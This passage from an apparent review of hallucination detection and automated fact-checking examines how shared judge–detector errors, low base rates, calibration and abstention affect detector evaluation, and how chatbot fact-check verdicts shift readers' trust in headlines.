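The answers that people check to test a judge also have to resemble the ones it will label. Valjakka and colleagues limited the length of the models' answers, and 258 of the 900 broke off mid-text. On complete answers, Claude Opus 4.7 with the correctness prompt had a kappa of 0.81 with the main annotator, almost the same as the second annotator's 0.83. On answers that broke off, Claude's kappa fell to 0.58 and the second annotator's only to 0.75. The best judges therefore came close to human agreement on complete answers. The paper's conclusion that every automatic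 method agreed with the annotator substantially less than another person did is too strong for these answers, though it is true of the long ones that broke off.

These results come from English questions with short references and from answers by three fairly small models, so they can't establish how well a judge labels a page-long report from a current model. The main results also rely on one annotator's labels, which were not reconciled with the second annotator's, and the researchers did not record how often the annotators looked beyond the reference. The annotators could use AI tools to help check facts, though not as the only basis for a label, so a human label might occasionally repeat an error that a tool and a judge had in common.

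### When the judge and the detector make the same mistakes

Even a judge with high agreement can distort a comparison if it makes the same errors as a detector. Suppose a benchmark has 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. The judge misses 10 of the wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, so it labels 30 answers as hallucinated. It agrees with the truth on 90% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.78, about the same as the best judges in the study.

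A detector that misses the same 10 answers as the judge flags exactly the 30 that the judge labelled as hallucinated. Its measured recall, the share of labelled hallucinations that it flags, is 100% (30 of 30), but its true recall is 75% (30 of 40). The table compares it with two other detectors, neither of which flags a correct answer.

| Detector | True recall | Measured recall | True precision | Measured precision |
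|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the same 10 as the judge | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misses 10 others | 75% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Misses none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The first two detectors are equally good, but the benchmark gives the first a perfect score and the second a mediocre one. It penalizes the second detector twice, because it also counts the 10 errors that only that detector caught as false alarms. The flawless detector ranks below the one that makes the same mistakes as the judge. A larger benchmark with the same pattern of errors would give the same ranking.

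How often this happens depends on what the judge and the detector have in common. The risk is highest when the detector is itself a language model with a similar prompt, as in the Trivia+ test that used labels from a closely related judge. A probe trained on a judge's labels can also reproduce that judge's errors. A detector that only counts words can't share a judge's false beliefs, although length may affect both.

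Using a judge from another company reduces the risk less than one might hope. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the main annotator on 123 of the 900 answers and Claude Opus 4.7 on 112. If these disagreements were unrelated, the two judges would agree with each other on about 77% of the answers, a kappa of roughly 0.54. Valjakka and colleagues found kappas of 0.719 to 0.879 among the commercial judges that applied the correctness criterion. Even the lowest is far above 0.54, so the judges must have disagreed with the annotator on many of the same answers. The annotator may have been wrong in some of those cases, but in the rest a second judge would have confirmed the first one's mistake.

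People can find errors shared by the judge and the detector only if they also check answers on which the two agree. Reviewing just the disagreements takes less work, but the judge and the first detector in the table never disagree, so reviewers would have nothing to check. Both accept the same 70 answers, 10 of which are wrong. A reviewer who checked 20 of the 70 at random would find about three of the errors on average, with only a 3% chance of finding none.

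## From a score to a decision about a text

Even with perfect labels, a high AUROC is not enough to decide whether to believe a particular flag. It summarises a detector's ranking over all thresholds, but someone who uses the detector has to pick one threshold and flag every text that scores above it. The share of those flags that are correct depends on how common hallucinations are in the texts, which the AUROC does not measure.

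### When hallucinations are rare

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the prevalence of hallucinations in real peer reviews of research papers. It counts a reviewer's claim as a hallucination if the submitted paper does not support it or contradicts it. People wrote these reviews, so the term here covers human mistakes. For instance, one reviewer asked why a threshold was set to 0.5, when the paper gave it as 0.2. Two experts compared 1,161 reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference with the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found 20 hallucinations, a prevalence of about 1.7%.

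Suppose a detector catches 80% of the reviews with a hallucination and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It would raise 16 true flags (80% of 20) and 114 false ones (10% of 1,141), so only 12% of its flags would be right. If π is the prevalence, *r* the share of hallucinations caught and *f* the share of sound texts wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*].

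If half the reviews contained a hallucination, the same detector's flags would be right 89% of the time.

This imaginary detector is good by the standards of the field. If the scores of sound and hallucinated reviews follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93. The next table shows how moving the threshold would change its results on the 1,161 reviews.

| Sound reviews wrongly flagged | Hallucinations caught | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
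|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 19 | 342 | 5% |
| 10% | 80% | 16 | 114 | 12% |
| 1% | 42% | 8 | 11 | 42% |

The AUROC is the same in every row. An editor who checks each flagged review by hand might accept the results in the second row, but automatically accusing reviewers of errors would require better results than those in the third.

Other tasks have very different prevalences. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, calculates that if 2% of references were bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. As the paper notes, prevalence doesn't change how the tools rank on this measure, because the ranking depends only on the ratio *r*/*f*. But the tool with the best ratio may also miss the most errors. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) reports much higher prevalences, with hallucination rates of 44% to 77%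 for five models that answer questions about medical images. At those rates, the imaginary detector's flags would be right 86–96% of the time.

### Detectors trained on planted errors

A language model created most of the errors in HalluPeer by altering sentences in real reviews. Lin and colleagues trained two open models on reviews altered this way from another conference, ICLR 2024, and ran them on the 1,161 real reviews. They compared the trained models with models that were only prompted.

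| Detector | Hallucinations caught (of 20) | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 16 | 264 | 6% |

On synthetic NeurIPS reviews, 87% of the trained Qwen3 detector's flags were right, compared with 7% on real ones. Most of this drop occurred because errors were rarer in the real reviews. About half the synthetic test reviews contained an error, compared with 1.7% of the real ones, and that difference alone would have lowered the figure to about 10%. The rest of the drop occurred because the detector wrongly flagged 22% of the sound real reviews, up from about 13% of the sound synthetic ones. The sound synthetic reviews may have been easier to judge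 because Lin and colleagues had tried to build the benchmark from reliable reviews. The detector also wrongly flagged some reviews that accurately repeated a paper's exaggerated claims.

Lin and colleagues emphasise that their trained detector found all 20 hallucinations, but GPT-OSS-120B did so without training, and the untrained Qwen3 missed only one. Training more clearly reduced false flags, from 337 to 252. The difference between 3 and 252 false flags is clear, whereas the difference between catching 17 and 20 hallucinations is uncertain because there were only 20 to catch.

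A second check gave a similar result. Experts inspected 200 consecutive flags that a trained detector had raised on a larger set of 13,803 reviews and confirmed 11 (5.5%).

A detector like this can still save work, because someone looking for errors would read 272 reviews instead of 1,161. Lin and colleagues propose using it this way, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision.

### Scores that match error rates

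The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a hallucination is nine times as bad as checking a sound text, it is best to flag every text with more than a 10% chance of containing one. This rule works only if the detector's scores are calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, about 30% of the texts it scores at about 0.3 contain a hallucination.

To measure calibration, researchers sort texts into groups by score. Cherif uses ten groups. If group *b* has *n*_b of the *N* texts, then

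expected calibration error = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |hallucination rate in group *b* − average score in group *b*|.

A group with an average score of 0.9 and a hallucination rate of 70%, for example, has a gap of 0.2.

Calibration also depends on prevalence. On a benchmark where half the texts contain hallucinations, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds of a hallucination are 9 to 1. If the detector gave the same score to one of the peer reviews, where the starting odds are 20 to 1,141, the chance of a hallucination would be only about 14%. A designer who knows the new prevalence can correct the scores, but measuring it may require experts to read a thousand texts.

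A low calibration error does not make a detector useful. A detector that gave every peer review a score of 1.7% would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell any two reviews apart. In *R2VC* (2026), a paper on fact-checking with confidence scores, Qwen3 14B had a calibration error of only 0.044 on FEVER, but just 64% of its verdicts were right. A smaller Qwen model inside the paper's system was right 83% of the time.

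### Declining to give a verdict

A system can also abstain when it is unsure. Researchers then report coverage, the share of claims the system answers, and selective accuracy, its accuracy on those claims. Either number alone can mislead. For example, a system that answers only one easy claim in a hundred can have a selective accuracy of 100%.

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested this on 95 claims with GPT-5.4. The selective system could search the web and academic papers, run code, and answer "uncertain". The counts below are calculated from the percentages Yang reports.

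| System | Claims answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 95 | 92 | 3 | 96.8% |
| Web search | 95 | 93 | 2 | 97.9% |
| Selective system | 89 | 87 | 2 | 97.8% |

The selective system made two errors, the same number as plain web search, even though it answered six fewer claims and Yang describes abstention as a safety-oriented mechanism. Plain search must have judged at least four of those six claims correctly, since it made only two errors. Yang acknowledges that plain search did better overall and that 95 claims is a small sample. The test was also too easy to show much benefit from abstaining, because there were so few errors to avoid.

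Abstention has a larger effect where errors are common. Saju, Bleier and colleagues' *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was 73% accurate but declined to classify 43% of the claims, while Llama 3.1 8B was 63% accurate and declined 10%. If both accuracies refer to the answered claims, as GPT-4o's must since it answered only 57%, GPT-4o classified about 42% of all claims correctly and 15% incorrectly, compared with 56% and 33% for Llama. A user who can send unanswered claims to a person might prefer GPT-4o, while one who needs as many correct answers as possible might prefer Llama.

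The benefit also depends on the confidence score used to decide when to abstain. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model check its own answers to multiple-choice science questions. With an allowed error rate of 10%, the model could answer 46% of the questions using this check, but only 1% using average token probabilities. On questions that invite misconceptions, the check did worse than the total log-probability of the answer.

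If the confidence score is unreliable, abstaining can increase the error rate. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) concludes that abstaining consistently reduces error on scientific claims and questions, but its results for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, conflict with this. For all six models, the error rate was higher when the system answered only the 80% of questions it was most confident about than when it answered all of them. GPT-4o mini's error rate, for example, rose from 51.5% to 56.0%.

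The results on the other dataset, SciFact, are also weak support. A version of the system that ignored the evidence and always gave the non-committal answer scored 100%, which implies that every claim in the test had that label.

Conformal methods choose a threshold on a labelled sample to guarantee that the rate of a given error stays below a chosen limit, such as 10%. The guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the sample, which roughly means drawn from the same source in the same way. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applied such a method to evidence on FEVER claims. With a target of 90%, it achieved 83% for supporting evidence and 82% for refuting evidence. The paper attributes part of the shortfall to differences between Wikipedia pages. If the guarantee can fail within one dataset, it is unlikely to hold for a chatbot whose users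 keep asking about new subjects.

### What verdicts do to readers

A correct verdict helps only if people respond to it sensibly. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised experiment with 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw no fact-checks, some always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks written by a person.

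ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts its accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Compared with seeing no fact-checks, always seeing ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 0.9. The experiment therefore found no clear average effect, despite the paper's title. It did find clear harms in particular cases, with belief falling by 12.8 points for true headlines that ChatGPT called false and rising by 9.1 points for false headlines it was unsure about.

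The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points. They were always right, opened with a plain verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, so this result doesn't show that readers trust people more than AI. DeVerna and colleagues also collected those responses a year later, in 2024, at reviewers' request.

How often a "false" verdict is right also depends on how common false headlines are. ChatGPT called 22 headlines false, and 18 of them (82%) were. With the same error rates, in a news feed where 5% of headlines were false, a "false" verdict would be right only 19% of the time.

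The model was ChatGPT 3.5, tested in March 2023 without web search, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two later experiments with GPT-5.1 and web search. The 705 participants rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each with a chatbot, and rated it again. The researchers had given the chatbots a left-wing or right-wing slant, which made little difference to the results. The chatbots correctly labelled 80–91% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones. The table gives the average change in trust.

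| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

This study measured trust instead of belief and had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so it is not a strict replication. But right and wrong verdicts moved trust in opposite directions, so the verdicts themselves must have had an effect. A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust about as much as a right one increased it. Unlike the uncertain verdicts in the earlier study, "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines.

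The chatbots' accuracy may not carry over to new rumours. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbots had instructions to cite such sites where possible, so they could often have found a published verdict, which Glockner and colleagues call leaked evidence.

### What professional fact-checkers ask for

*Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) surveys the technology from the point of view of the people who would use it. It draws on interviews by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, with professionals from 24 organisations. Most interviewees did not expect to use tools that give verdicts for the foreseeable future. They wanted help finding claims worth checking, recognising claims that someone had already checked, and retrieving evidence, including from recordings and documents in other languages.

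They are reluctant partly because an organisation that publishes a wrong fact-check can lose its readers' trust. Many claims also need an explanation of what is misleading about them more than a label. Nakov and colleagues therefore suggest that automated verdicts may be more useful inside the newsroom, where a fact-checker sees the evidence and reasoning before writing an article.

*From Trust to Truth* (2025), a newer interview study of fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine, reached similar conclusions. The interviewees complained that AI tools handled easy cases, which take people little time anyway, but failed on the difficult ones where they wanted help. The German fact-checkers saw AI as support for their decisions, not a replacement for them.

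Several of these requests avoid the threshold problem. A tool that sorts the day's claims by how much they deserve checking only needs a useful order, because the fact-checker works down the list until time runs out. A ranking measure like the AUROC is much better suited to that job than to a published verdict. False matches from a tool that finds earlier fact-checks also do little harm, because a person can compare the two claims in seconds.

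### Advice on deployment in the surveys

The surveys cover the step from a score to a decision unevenly. Kang and colleagues report the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures the benefit of abstaining, and Shorinwa and colleagues discuss calibration at length. Alansari and Luqman collect AUROCs, but a user can't work out from those how many flags will be right.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, recommends using formal proof for the parts of a system that designers can specify exactly, using conformal methods for the rest, and stating which guarantee covers which part. This advice follows from the theory, and the survey names exchangeability as a condition. The FEVER result suggests that designers should also test whether the promised rate holds on their own data.

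Nakov and colleagues' advice against publishing automated verdicts is well supported by what fact-checkers told Full Fact. Their technical argument, that checking complex claims requires an understanding AI lacks, has weakened in the five years since they made it. The argument from reputation is still strong, because even a system that is right 90% of the time would publish one wrong verdict in ten.

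They have less evidence for their view that keeping a person in the loop can be ideal. They describe this approach as not fully explored and cite no experiment comparing the accuracy of fact-checkers with and without a tool. The experiments on headlines give some reason to doubt it, since readers often followed wrong verdicts. But those readers were members of the public, and a professional with the evidence on screen may well do better.

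Some newer warnings against deployment also go further than their evidence supports. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on English claims fell from 80% to 17% after edits to the most relevant evidence. But the test counted only "refuted" as correct, so if an edit removed the contradiction between the claim and the evidence, a model that faithfully followed the evidence would be marked wrong. Both models were also small and dated from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how current systems would handle altered evidence.
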